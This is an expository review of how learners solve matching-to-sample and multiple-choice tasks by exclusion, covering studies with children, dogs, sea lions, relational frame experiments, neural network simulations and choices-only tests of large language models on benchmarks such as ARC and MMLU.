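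Rewards may help with both the choice and the learning. Carr (2003) found that only one of seven young children with autism consistently chose by exclusion and learned the new names. When correct exclusion choices earned rewards, five of the other six chose consistently and four improved on the tests of learning. The study had no separate group that got more practice without rewards, so practice could also have contributed.

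Dogs have shown a simpler kind of learning. Zaine, Domeniconi and de Rose (2016), in *Exclusion performance and learning by exclusion in dogs*, trained four border collies to choose one object of a pair. All four then picked an unfamiliar object over one they knew to be wrong, and after up to four exclusion trials per pair, three had learned to choose the unfamiliar object for itself, not just by rejecting the other. The task had no names or samples, so the dogs only had to learn that an object was good, whereas Whisky had to learn which of two good toys went with which word.

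Evidence from chimpanzees is mostly about whether they choose by exclusion, rather than whether they learn from doing so. In *Chimpanzee Responding During Matching to Sample*, Beran and Washburn (2002) had three chimpanzees match photographs to geometric symbols. Some of the photographs already had a symbol and others did not. Wolff and colleagues count this study among the demonstrations of exclusion in animals from sea lions to bees. To test whether a chimpanzee has also learned a match it made by exclusion, the researcher has to present two symbols together that it previously chose this way. Fugazza and colleagues list chimpanzees, rhesus monkeys and sea lions among the animals that have chosen correctly by exclusion without learning the new relation.

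Two California sea lions provide the best evidence that exclusion can add new items to an equivalence class. In *Sea Lions and Equivalence*, Kastak and Schusterman (2002) studied sea lions that had already formed two classes of ten items each. In the exclusion trials, the sample was a familiar member of one class, and the options were a familiar member of the other class and a new item. The sea lions reliably rejected the familiar option and picked the new one. Kastak and Schusterman then gave them problems that exclusion could not solve, and the sea lions immediately grouped the new items with the right classes.

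The sea lions may have succeeded where the dogs failed because they had less to learn. Whisky had to link an unfamiliar word to an unfamiliar toy, while a sea lion had to link one unfamiliar item to a sample that already belonged with nine others. This explanation would fit Schenk and colleagues' finding that preschool children needed existing classes before exclusion helped them. It remains a guess, because there were only two sea lions and no direct comparison between the tasks. A designer could test it by giving the same learners new items with familiar samples in one condition and unfamiliar samples in another, followed by the same follow-up test.

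## Testing for opposition when sameness plus exclusion would give the same answers

Researchers also use matching-to-sample to look for relations other than equivalence. Relational frame theory, Steven Hayes's behavioural account of language, holds that people learn to relate things as the same, opposite, different, or more and less, and can then apply each relation to items whose physical features don't support it. O'Hora, Roche and colleagues (2002), in *Response latencies to multiple derived stimulus relations*, give the example of a person who treats a nickel as greater than a dime when the context is size, but as less when the context is value.

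If the theory is right, people can pass some matching tests by working out that two items are opposites. But someone who knows only which items are equivalent and rules out the others would often choose the same options.

### The standard experiment

The experiment begins by giving meaning to two arbitrary symbols. In O'Hora and colleagues' version, the symbols were strings of characters, such as six question marks. When the sample was a short line and the options were a short, a medium and a long line, one symbol (SAME) meant the short line was right, and the other (OPPOSITE) meant the long line was right. Participants then had to respond correctly to new sets of items without feedback.

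The next phase uses items with no physical relation to each other. With A1 as the sample, participants learn to pick B1 and C1 when they see SAME, and B2 and C2 when they see OPPOSITE. The test trials present B items with C items, a combination that never appeared in training. *The transformation of consequential functions in accordance with the relational frames* (Whelan and Barnes-Holmes, 2004) and *Transformation of Avoidance Response Functions in Accordance with Same and Opposite Relational Frames* (Dymond, Roche and colleagues, 2007) belong to this line of research.

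The most important trial shows SAME with B2 as the sample, and the expected answer is C2. O'Hora and colleagues define opposites as things that differ to the same degree from a particular point on one dimension, as cool and warm do. If that point is m, the opposite of x is 2m − x, and the opposite of 2m − x is x. B2 and C2 are both opposites of A1, so they should be the same as each other.

Difference is a looser relation than opposition, since two things that differ from A1 may also differ from each other. But if only two values are possible, anything different from A1 is also its opposite. A test with only two plausible options therefore can't distinguish a person who has derived opposition from one who has derived only difference.

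### How equivalence and exclusion give the same answers

Alonso-Alvarez and Pérez-González (2017), in *Contextual control over equivalence and nonequivalence explains apparent arbitrary applicable relational responding*, proposed that participants might take SAME to mean "pick an item equivalent to the sample" and OPPOSITE to mean "pick an item that is not equivalent to it". The two accounts predict the same choice on all four tests:

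| Cue and sample | Choice | Reason under opposition | Reason under equivalence and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAME, B1 | C1 | Both are the same as A1 | Both are equivalent to A1 |
| OPPOSITE, B1 | C2 | B1 is the same as A1, and C2 is opposite to A1 | B1 is equivalent to A1, and C2 is not |
| OPPOSITE, B2 | C1 | C1 is the same as A1, and B2 is opposite to A1 | C1 is equivalent to A1, and B2 is not |
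| SAME, B2 | C2 | Both are opposite to A1 | C1 is not equivalent to B2, which leaves C2 |

Only the last row needs exclusion. Under this account, participants have no reason to think B2 and C2 belong together, and they pick C2 because they have ruled out C1.

Many of these tests include a third option, which should make exclusion harder. But in the procedure that Alonso-Alvarez and Pérez-González criticise, the third option also appears in training, where it is never correct. They argue that participants may automatically reject it on the test, which would again leave only C2.

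To show that this could happen, they trained three college students without lines or any other physical scale. The students learned to match A1 to B1 and A2 to B2, then to keep those pairs when they saw the cue X1 and swap them when they saw X2. Further tests confirmed that X1 and X2 worked as cues for equivalence and non-equivalence. The two cues then led to the same choices as SAME and OPPOSITE.

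Alonso-Alvarez and Pérez-González (2018), in *Analysis of apparent demonstrations of responding in accordance with relational frames*, extended this in two experiments with nine students in total. The first used a wider range of same-and-opposite tests, and X1 and X2 again produced the usual pattern, which either account could explain. The second trained new students in the same way but added test trials on which the accounts predict different choices. These students chose as equivalence and exclusion predict. Alonso-Alvarez and Pérez-González concluded that SAME and OPPOSITE had probably worked the same way in the earlier studies.

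These results show that a person can pass the standard tests without deriving opposition. They are weaker evidence about what earlier participants did, because two cues can lead to the same choices for different reasons. X2 training taught the students to swap pairs between two classes, so they unsurprisingly treated X2 as "not equivalent". By contrast, participants in the earlier studies had learned OPPOSITE by picking the line most unlike the sample.

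Alonso-Alvarez and Pérez-González (2021) came closer to those participants' experience in *Equivalence class analysis of responding consistent with the relational frame of opposition*, which reports two experiments with six students. X2 again led to the derived choices that researchers had attributed to opposition. But when the students matched physical items under X2, they picked ones that differed from the sample instead of the one that differed most. A separate cue, DIFFERENT, which meant only that the right option differed from the sample, led to the same derived choices. The standard tests evidently can't distinguish a cue that means "opposite" from one that just means "different".

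### Three cues and three different choices

Stewart, Dymond and Roche (2019) published a rejoinder with the same main title as the 2018 paper. Their best counterexample is an older experiment that trained people with three cues instead of two, reported by Steele and Hayes (1991) in *Stimulus equivalence and arbitrarily applicable relational responding*. With physical items, SAME meant choosing the option identical to the sample, OPPOSITE meant choosing the option furthest from it, and DIFFERENT meant choosing any option not identical to it.

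In their second experiment, Steele and Hayes showed participants C1 with the options B1, B2 and N3 under each cue. Participants chose B1 under SAME, B2 under DIFFERENT and N3 under OPPOSITE. If DIFFERENT and OPPOSITE had both meant "not equivalent", participants should have chosen the same way under both cues.

This rules out the simplest version of the exclusion account for that experiment. It doesn't conflict with the 2021 result, because Steele and Hayes gave participants a separate option for each cue. It also doesn't rule out exclusion altogether, because a person could reach N3 by rejecting B1 as the answer for SAME and B2 as the answer for DIFFERENT. Steele and Hayes acknowledged that such an explanation was possible, though complicated.

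Stewart and colleagues also cite studies that taught children to combine opposites. Combining an even number of opposite relations gives "same", and combining an odd number gives "opposite". They argue that this pattern differs from both sameness and difference. That is true when there are three or more values, but when there are only two, each "different" step also switches to the other value, as each link does under derived reject control. The pattern is therefore evidence of opposition only if the test also offers an option that is different from the sample but not its opposite.

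A learner can also learn the combining rule through direct training. *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding* describes an example from a 2026 review involving NARS, an artificial reasoning system. The researchers explicitly taught NARS that two opposite relations combine to give sameness before giving it the standard A, B and C relations. Success on the new items would show that NARS could apply the rule to them, but not that it had worked out the rule for itself.

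Response times don't settle the dispute either. According to O'Hora and colleagues, Steele and Hayes found that people took longer to combine two opposite relations than two same relations. Someone using exclusion might also be slower, because they would have to rule out C1 before picking C2.

### Whether people reject an option that was never right

The exclusion account depends on people rejecting the third option because it was never right in training. Stewart and colleagues object that nobody had tested this assumption. Plazas and Peña's work with dummy stimuli supports the assumption indirectly to some extent, because some of their students apparently avoided the two dummies that were always wrong. Other students made errors that avoiding them would have prevented, so it isn't safe to assume that everyone rejects such options automatically.

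A designer could test the assumption by adding trials with an unrelated sample where C3 is the right choice, so that C3 is right as often as C1 and C2. Participants who had rejected C3 only because it was never right should then divide their choices between C2 and C3 when they see SAME with B2. If they still choose C2, they must have another reason for preferring it.

Stewart and colleagues also question the second 2018 experiment. They argue that people try to respond consistently, so participants who had been using sameness and opposition might switch to exclusion when no answer on a test trial fits those relations. This could explain the results, but it also makes the opposition account harder to refute. Designers can reduce the problem by using trials that have an answer under both accounts, and by checking responses on the first such trial, before participants can change strategy.

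### Measuring what else the relation changes

If a person relates two items as opposites, teaching something about one should change how the person responds to the other. Relational frame theorists call this transformation of function. It is broader than the transfer of function used to identify equivalence classes, because the second item's new function can differ from the one taught for the first.

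In *Transformation of Thought Suppression Functions Via Same and Opposite Relations*, Stewart, Hooper and colleagues (2014) used buttons that produced one, two or three electronic peals. Participants learned which button to press for each of three written items, including B2, which went with one peal. They then learned relations between those items and new ones. Stewart, Dymond and Roche report that participants always chose one peal for items that were the same as B2 and three peals for items that were opposite to it. A person who knew only that an item was not the same as B2 could have chosen either two or three.

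This is the best evidence in the rejoinder that people derive opposition, because the middle value makes it possible for "different" and "opposite" to lead to different answers. The relational training also included the written items for the other two buttons, so anyone repeating the experiment should check that the training did not already favour the three-peal item over the two-peal one.

In another experiment that Stewart and colleagues cite, Perez, de Almeida and de Rose established one item as the same as a happy face and another as the opposite of a happy face. Participants then responded to the second item as they would to a sad face, both on a happy-sad rating scale and on the Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure, which uses response speed to measure how people relate items. Comparing only happy and sad would have the same weakness as a two-option matching test, since participants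 could reach sad by ruling out happy. A rating scale is more informative if participants can choose a neutral point.

An outcome with two values, such as avoiding or not avoiding something, has this weakness too. Moving the test outside the matching task helps only if participants can also respond in a way that fits "different" but not "opposite".

Another approach is to remove the competing options. In *Derived asymmetric and transitive relations using the go/no‐go procedure with compound stimuli*, Modenesi and Debert (2026) had students respond to some combinations of items and withhold the response to others, with red and blue backgrounds as cues. All four students in the first experiment showed the derived relations, as did all three in the second, which left out the training with physical relations. The students could not find the answer by ruling out other options, because each trial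 had none, but they could still have responded by deciding which combinations did not belong. The experiments tested asymmetric relations, so they do not show whether the students could have derived opposition.

### A worked example with three options

Suppose a designer uses three cues, SAME, OPPOSITE and DIFFERENT, as Steele and Hayes did, with A1 as the sample. Under SAME and OPPOSITE, participants choose from all three B items or all three C items. B1 and C1 are correct under SAME, and B3 and C3 are correct under OPPOSITE. Under DIFFERENT, participants choose only between B1 and B2, where B2 is correct, or between C1 and C2, where C2 is correct. Every option is now correct on some trials, so participants can't rule one out on the grounds that it never earned a reward.

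The test presents B items with C1, C2 and C3 as the options. Besides opposition and exclusion, the designer should consider a third strategy, grouping items that were correct under the same cue. A participant using it would match B3 with C3 because both were correct under OPPOSITE, without working out how either relates to A1.

| Cue and sample | Opposition | Equivalence and exclusion | Grouping by cue |
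|---|---|---|---|
| SAME, B1 | C1 | C1 | C1 |
| SAME, B3 | C3 | C2 or C3 | C3 |
| OPPOSITE, B1 | C3 | C2 or C3 | C2 or C3 |
| OPPOSITE, B3 | C1 | C1 | C1 or C2 |

The last two columns assume that participants treat OPPOSITE as "not the same". If they guess evenly where two options remain, and each trial type appears equally often, either shortcut gives a score of 75 per cent overall. Scoring each type separately shows which shortcut a participant used. If the designer leaves out C2, both shortcuts give a score of 100 per cent on every type, and the test can no longer detect them.

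In Steele and Hayes's experiment, participants who saw SAME with B3 picked C3 from these three options. That is better evidence than the same choice from two live options, but participants who grouped the stimuli by cue would also pick C3. A participant might also pass by consistently guessing C3 whenever exclusion leaves C2 and C3.

The designer can therefore add a test of transformation of function:

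1. Teach the participant to press a button for one beep after A1. Use unrelated items to teach the buttons for two and three beeps, so that each button is right equally often.
2. Show C1, C2 and C3 separately, without a cue or feedback, and let the participant choose any of the three buttons.
3. Repeat the procedure with new items. For half of the participants, start with three beeps after A1 instead of one.

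A participant who has derived opposition should give C3 three beeps in the first version and one beep in the second. A participant who knows only that C3 differs from A1 must guess between two buttons in either version. Even one who repeats the same guess throughout a set has only a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the far end in all five sets, if the guesses for different sets are independent.

The responses to C2 are a check on that condition. Training marked C2 only as different from A1, so it could go with either remaining button. A habit of choosing extremes could explain the result if the participant always gives both C2 and C3 the button at the far end, but not if only C3 reliably goes there.

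Five buttons would also show which rule for opposites the participant had learned. Suppose A1 goes with two beeps on a scale from one to five. Under O'Hora and colleagues' definition, the opposite is four, which is as far above the midpoint as two is below it. But Steele and Hayes rewarded participants for picking the option furthest from the sample, which here would be five. With only three buttons and A1 at one end, both rules give the same answer.

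## Extra checks when the learner is a simulated network

Before a network can learn to match items, a researcher has to turn each item into numbers. This encoding can determine the result of an equivalence test before training begins, so simulations need some checks that studies with people do not.

### How the encoding can decide the result

Suppose a network has six input positions, one for each item, in the order A1, B2, C1, C2, B1, A2. A position holds 1 if its item is present and 0 if it is absent. Vernucio and Debert (2016), in *Computational Simulation of Equivalence Class Formation Using the go/no-go Procedure*, used this encoding in their second experiment. It produces these inputs:

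| Pair | Type | Input |
|---|---|---|
| A1 with B1 | Taught | 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| B1 with A1 | Symmetry | 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| A1 with C1 | Transitivity | 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| C1 with A1 | Combined | 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| A1 with A1 | Reflexivity | 1 0 0 0 0 0 |

The network receives the same input for a taught pair and its reversal, so once it has learned the pair, it always passes the symmetry test. The encoding also cannot present A1 twice, so researchers cannot test reflexivity. That leaves only the two transitive relations to test, out of the fourteen untaught relations that AB and BC training should yield. Vernucio and Debert acknowledged the problem with symmetry and tested only AC.

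Giving each item separate positions as a sample and as a comparison creates the opposite problem, which affected the feedforward network that Carrillo and colleagues trained. If C1 has only been a comparison, training has never adjusted the connections from its sample position, so failing a trial with C1 as the sample is weak evidence that the network could not have formed a class.

A better encoding gives each item the same code in both roles and marks the role separately. When C1 becomes the sample, the network can then use what it learned when C1 was a comparison, but it still has to work out the reversed relation.

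### Early models and what they built in

In 1993, Barnes and Hampson published RELNET, a feedforward network that simulated matching-to-sample. It used extra input units to mark the sample. According to Vernucio and Debert, Tovar and Torres objected in 2012 that these units stayed constant across trials and could determine the output by themselves. *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes* (Tovar and Westermann, 2017) adds that the encoding had partly trained the network on the transitive relations.

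In a 2007 simulation by Lyddy and Barnes-Holmes, the RELNET network showed untaught relations only after one-to-many training. That result is closer to how people perform than the one reported by Carrillo and colleagues, whose networks did best after a linear series. But if the encoding helped produce RELNET's answers, the resemblance is weak evidence that RELNET learned as people do.

Tovar and Westermann's own model has one unit per item and a connection between every pair of units. It learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together. The connections work in both directions, so symmetry is built in. The researchers did not test reflexivity.

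Transitivity does develop during training. After about eleven rounds of AB and BC trials, B1 had begun to activate A1 on the BC trials. A1 and C1 were then active together, and a connection grew between them even though no trial had shown both. This process needs only the correct pairs, so the model shows how a learner could link A1 to C1 without knowing what to reject.

Tovar and Westermann compared the model's connection strengths with people's accuracy and speed. In one case, they compared a strength of 0.85 with a score of about 85 per cent from children. These numbers are not on the same scale, because the model picks the comparison that receives the most input. Even a weak connection to C1 would produce a perfect score if there were no connection to C2.

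The researchers also simulated the children without functional speech in Devany and colleagues' study. They halved the learning rate and required joint activity of 0.72, rather than 0.70, to strengthen a connection. The model still learned the taught pairs, but the transitive connections almost disappeared. Because the researchers chose these settings to reproduce a known failure, the simulation can't show that the children failed for the same reason. It does predict that teaching AB thoroughly before introducing AC should help, which a teacher could test.

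*Equivalence Projective Simulation as a Framework for Modeling Formation of Stimulus Equivalence* (Mofrad, Yazidi and colleagues, 2020) describes a program with even more built in. The program stores items in a network of one-way links. When it learns to go from A1 to B1, it also strengthens the link from B1 to A1. On a transitivity trial, it searches for the most probable path from the sample to each option. Suppose each correct step has a probability of 0.9 and each wrong step 0.1. The best path from A1 to C1 then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the best path to C2 has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The program picks C1 with a probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09), or 90 per cent.

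This model can't show that symmetry or transitivity emerges from training, because its designers wrote both into the program. They left out reflexivity on the grounds that researchers usually take it for granted in adults. The model is more useful for studying what weakens performance. In one set of simulations, making the model forget ten times as fast cut its score on taught relations from about 85 to 60 per cent, and its score on transitivity from about 80 to 40 per cent.

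One version of the program also learns by elimination. After an error, it strengthens the links to all the options it did not choose. With two options, this strengthens only the correct link, but with three, it strengthens a correct link and a wrong one equally. Mofrad and colleagues published an enhanced model in 2021.

### Networks that reversed the classes

Vernucio and Debert's networks received two items at a time and had one output unit. An output of at least 0.85 counted as "go", meaning that the items belonged together, and an output of at most 0.15 counted as "no-go". Vernucio and Debert trained the networks to respond "go" to A1-B1, A2-B2, B1-C1 and B2-C2, and "no-go" to the four pairs that combined items from different classes.

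In the first experiment, the networks also learned a separate class, X-Y-Z, including the XZ relation that would otherwise be untaught, to stand in for the experience that people bring to a test. With this class, four of six runs formed the planned classes. Without it, two of six did, and three gave the inverse pattern, with "no-go" for A1-C1 and "go" for A1-C2. The remaining run matched the inverse pattern on all but one pair.

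Carrigan and Sidman's analysis predicts the inverse pattern for a learner under reject control. Vernucio and Debert report a similar explanation from Tovar and Torres, who had also seen inverse patterns when they left out the extra class.

The training does not favour the planned answers. If we swap B1 with B2 and then swap "go" with "no-go", the eight taught pairs stay the same, but every answer on the AC test reverses. A network with no bias towards either response should therefore produce the inverse pattern as often as the planned one. Two planned runs and three inverse runs are consistent with this.

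The wrong pairs evidently mattered as much as the right ones, but the results can't show which pairs controlled a particular run. A network could produce the planned pattern either by linking the right pairs or by treating two "no-go" relations as a "go", like a person who reasons in terms of two teams.

The extra class upsets this balance by adding three "go" pairs and no "no-go" pairs. It may teach the network something about classes, or it may just change how readily the network answers "go". A researcher could separate these explanations by replacing X-Y-Z with three unrelated "go" pairs. If the inverse pattern still disappeared, the network would not have needed an example of a complete class.

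Vernucio and Debert call the extra class essential, but six runs per condition are too few to establish this. The result was four passes against two, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 57 per cent of the time. Tovar and Torres found a similar result, with five of six runs passing when the extra class was included, which makes the claim more plausible.

### AutoHebb and practice across many episodes

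In *AutoHebb*, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) gave their networks far more prior experience. Each network practised for up to 100,000 episodes, with new items in every episode. Some of its weights changed only between episodes. Others started each episode at zero and changed by a Hebbian rule as the network learned the new items. The network also generated a control signal that determined how much these weights changed after each trial.

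The networks saw two items and answered "same group" or "different group". Each item was a random string of 100 numbers. An episode had three groups of three items, labelled here A-B-C, J-K-L and P-Q-R. The networks trained on 63 of the 81 ordered pairs and were tested on the other 18, which combined the first item of any group with the third item of any group. The test pairs included A with C, where the correct answer is "same group", and A with L, where it is "different group".

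Training included pairs of identical items and both orders of every other taught pair, so the test measured only transitivity. Unlike in an ordinary equivalence test, earlier episodes had rewarded correct answers to untaught pairs. The networks had learned from those episodes how to infer groups, and the test showed whether they could do so with new items.

Levine and colleagues stopped all learning before the test and averaged the score on "same" pairs with the score on "different" pairs. This average matters because 12 of the 18 answers are "different". A network that always answered "different" would get 67 per cent of the trials right, but its average would be 50 per cent.

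In a second test, they introduced a new item, D, after the usual training. The networks saw four trials on which D and C were in the same group, and then had to relate D to the other items. These were the scores, in per cent:

| Network | Same group | Different group | New item, same group | New item, different group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, one control signal | 93 | 96 | 89 | 83 |
| AutoHebb, two control signals | 91 | 95 | 80 | 87 |
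| ANML (control signal, no Hebbian rule) | 70 | 96 | 74 | 73 |
| 2F-ABCD (Hebbian rule, no control signal) | 74 | 95 | 32 | 82 |
| MAML (neither) | 27 | 73 | 94 | 7 |

Each score is an average over six separately trained networks, with 100 episodes each. The researchers had trained the networks only on the original task, so the second test was new to them. After four trials on which the answer was "same", MAML answered "same" almost every time, which is why the two kinds of answer need separate scores.

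A table of remembered wrong pairs would score 50 per cent on the original test, because training never showed any of the test pairs and there are no other options to eliminate. But a learner could pass using only the wrong pairs if it counted how many partners both items had been marked as different from. Training marks both A and C as different from K and Q, so they share two partners. A and L share only one, Q. The rule "answer 'same' if the items share two partners marked as different" gets all 18 test pairs right without using any "same" pairs.

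The new item, D, is a good check on this shortcut because training never marked it as different from anything. A learner that only counted shared wrong partners would therefore answer "different" every time. The 2F-ABCD network tended to answer "different", scoring 32 per cent on "same" pairs and 82 per cent on "different" pairs, though it may have needed more than four trials to learn about D. The AutoHebb networks scored at least 80 per cent on both, so they must have used the taught relation between C and D. They could still have counted wrong partners for the rest of the inference, for example by treating D as another C and then comparing C with A.

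Another check is to add more groups. With four groups, A and C share three wrong partners and A and L share two, so the rule above would answer "same" to every test pair. As Levine and colleagues added groups, AutoHebb stayed accurate on "same" pairs but became less accurate on "different" ones. The decline was gradual and also affected taught pairs, so crowded memory is at least as likely an explanation as counting shared wrong partners.

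When each group has four items, the first and last items in a group share no wrong partners, so counting cannot identify them as members of the same group. Levine and colleagues report that AutoHebb generalised to groups of four. If it succeeded on these end pairs, counting alone cannot explain its success.

AutoHebb's results are good evidence that a network can learn to infer groups and then do so with new items, but how it does this is less clear. Levine and colleagues worked out algorithms only for their ranking tasks, in which a network learns that A ranks above B and B above C. They also cite theoretical work in which kernel models, which judge new cases by their similarity to trained ones, could infer rankings but not groups. An algorithm for ranking therefore may not explain how AutoHebb infers groups.

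### A reasoning system that nobody has tested on the task

*Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* (Johansson, 2025) proposes replacing the neural network with a program that reasons with explicit statements. The program's encoding avoids the faults described above because A1 is the same term whether it appears as the sample or on the left or right.

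Johansson plans to teach the system symmetry and transitivity with X, Y and Z items before giving it the A, B and C items. He shows on paper that the correct answers would follow, but he did not run the program, so there are no scores.

The system could also pass by elimination. It rates each statement by f, the share of the evidence that supports it, and c, its confidence in that evidence. It then combines them into an expectation:

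c(f − 1/2) + 1/2.

With no evidence, c is 0 and the expectation is 0.5. With a lot of evidence, the expectation approaches 1 for a pair that always earned a reward and 0 for one that never did. Carrillo and colleagues' table of stored pairs has the same three values, so a future test would need the same audit of its wrong options.

### What to check in a simulation

1. **Write out the inputs.** Compare the input for every taught trial with the input for every test trial. If two are identical, the test trial measures memory. If a test trial relies on an input position that was always 0 in training, leave it out or change the encoding.

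2. **Run a benchmark agent for each suspected shortcut.** One agent is not enough, because different shortcuts can pass different tests. For AutoHebb's task, a table of stored pairs fails and an agent that counts shared wrong partners passes. Other useful agents ignore the order of a pair, always give the same answer, or pick whichever item earned the most rewards.

3. **Train many networks from different random starting weights.** If none of six runs passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 39 per cent. With 20 runs, the upper limit falls to 14 per cent, and with 60 it falls to 5 per cent. Testing one network on 100 sets of items doesn't replace this, because all 100 results depend on the same training run.

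4. **Report scores by run, relation and sample.** As with people, an average can hide runs that reversed the classes. Separate scores for each sample also show whether a network succeeds only with items that were samples in training.

5. **Hold some items out of the sample role.** A network that relies on one-way memory has no record to consult when such an item becomes the sample. This check works only if the encoding gives the item the same code in both roles. Otherwise, the network may fail because of its input.

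6. **Test reflexivity before and after training.** A network may be able to recognise identical inputs without having learned anything about the items. Before they had learned any pairs in an episode, Levine and colleagues' networks already answered "different" to everything except pairs of identical items. Getting reflexivity right after training would therefore tell us little about classes. A switch to picking the odd item after training would still point to reject control, as it does with people.

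7. **Inspect what the network has stored, and then change it.** Researchers can check whether items from the same class produce similar activity inside a network. Such clusters are weak evidence, because a table of stored pairs can have them too. In Carrillo and colleagues' linear series with biased options, the table's rows for A1 and B1 both contain zeros for every item in the other classes. If we add up the squared differences between two rows, the total is about 0.5 for items in the same class and 4.5 for items in different classes. This holds for all the items that had been samples. The table clusters them perfectly, yet it has derived nothing.

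A stronger test changes one taught relation and looks for an effect on an untaught one. After the network passes the AC test, the researcher can teach it to match A1 to B2 and A2 to B1, leave the BC pairs alone and repeat the AC test without feedback. A network that relates A to C through B should now pick C2 after A1. A table that has marked A1 and C2 as a wrong pair will keep picking C1. A network that stored a direct link between A1 and C1 during the first training, as Tovar and Westermann's model does, might also keep picking C1, so a failure to switch does not prove elimination. The researcher should also retest the BC pairs, because the new training may have damaged what the network learned about them.

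## Applying the same checks to large language models

Researchers often test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with multiple-choice questions, so a model can raise its score by ruling out options, as a person can on a matching trial. The researchers who built the networks in the previous section could list every training pair. Outsiders can't do this for a language model that learned by predicting trillions of words of text, so some of the laboratory checks need changes and others don't work.

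### Hiding the question

The simplest control is to show the model the options without the question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four positions, a model that uses no clues from the options should score 25 per cent.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave this choices-only test to four models, now several generations old, using questions from the benchmarks ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a program that always picks the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag. People wrote the correct answers in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have made the correct answers identifiable.

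Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Memory of the test.** They kept the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the correct answer four times. Only a model that had memorised the right letter could succeed, and the models almost never beat the baseline. This doesn't rule out memory of an answer's wording.
- **Judging each option alone.** The models marked each option true or false by itself. A model that accepted the correct option and t options in all scored 1/t, which is the partial-elimination formula again. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than the choices-only scores, so the models had gained something by comparing the options.
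- **Guessing the question.** LLaMA-2 wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. In 43 ARC cases, it picked the correct option and its question suited one of the options. In 42 per cent of these, the question meant the same as the original.

Newer models also do well when they see only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Without the question, all scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC. A learner who always ruled out two of the three wrong options and then guessed would average 50 per cent. Writing out their reasoning first helped the models on the full questions in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but on the options alone in only 15.

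### What a score above chance shows

A model may score above 25 per cent just because it picks one position more often than the others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a clear case from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 per cent without seeing the questions, but it picked A on 92 per cent of items, and A was correct on 29 per cent of them. This pattern alone would have produced a score of 28.7 per cent.

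A designer can calculate the score that a position habit alone would produce by multiplying the share of trials on which the model picks each position by the share on which that position is correct, then adding the results. The designer can also put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If the content of the options makes no difference, the four scores are the rates at which the model picks each position, so they must add up to 100 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12 per cent with the correct option first and 65 per cent with it last. Its four scores added up to 143 per cent, an average of 36, so it was using the content as well as favouring the later positions.

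A corrected score above chance shows that the options contain information the model can use, but not that the model relies on it when it is also given the question. Similarly, a learner who can reject B2 may still have chosen B1 by selecting it rather than by rejecting B2.

It also does not show that the model used a superficial cue. In the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues examined 180 chains of reasoning from three models. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, rejected options that were false in themselves or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83 per cent of the time when the model answered correctly and 9 per cent when it answered wrongly. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but Balepur and colleagues treat it as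 soft evidence, partly because it mentioned cues that they had planted in the options.

This defence doesn't apply to equivalence tests. A science test is meant to measure knowledge, and rejecting "spiders eat grass" takes some knowledge. But in a matching task with nonsense items, no option is true or false by itself. If a learner beats chance with the sample hidden, the test has a fault, such as a comparison that is correct more often than the others.

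### Options that point to the answer

In one ARC question, test-takers choose which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, and the model then picked the glass bottle. This is only one item, but it illustrates the standard advice to make all the options the same kind of thing.

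Making the options too similar can cause the opposite fault. Suppose the answer to a visual puzzle is a large black triangle, and the designer makes each wrong option by changing one feature:

- large black circle
- small black triangle
- large white triangle

Three of the four options are large, three are black and three are triangles. The correct option shares six features with the others in total, while each wrong option shares only four, so a learner who picks the most typical option will always be right without looking at the puzzle.

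The designer can fix this by using every combination of two features: black triangle, white triangle, black circle and white circle. Each option then has the same amount in common with the other three. A short program that always picks the most typical option, or always the least typical, can check a whole test for both faults.

### Removing the items that models can guess

A designer might also drop every item that a model can answer without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags such items by a majority vote of three strong models, because a single model's results are noisier.

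Ovcharov tested whether filtering a test's questions with one model protects the test against other models. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options for each of 11,990 questions in eight random orders. The model was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, and guessing would be expected to do that on fewer than one. Ovcharov dropped every question the model got right at least five times, along with a few that had too few readable answers, and kept 8,128.

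Haiku scored 20.4 per cent on the remaining questions without seeing them, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0 per cent. These two scores were 26.5 and 8.1 points higher than the models' position habits alone would have produced. The other ten models that had played no part in the filtering were within 1.5 points of their own baselines, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested later, was 24 points above its baseline. So even when one model can't score above chance without seeing the questions, a stronger one can.

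These models might have seen the questions during training, because the examination had been public since 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked for its exact wording, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6 per cent of cases, so it may have seen some of the material. However, it did no better on those questions than on the others when answering blind, so memory of the examination probably doesn't explain its score.

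Rewriting the wrong options lowered the blind score to 16.8 per cent. Ovcharov seems to go too far in considering this just as exploitable as a score above chance. A test-taker who ruled out the model's pick and guessed among the other three would be right (100 − 16.8)/3 = 27.7 per cent of the time, less than three points above chance.

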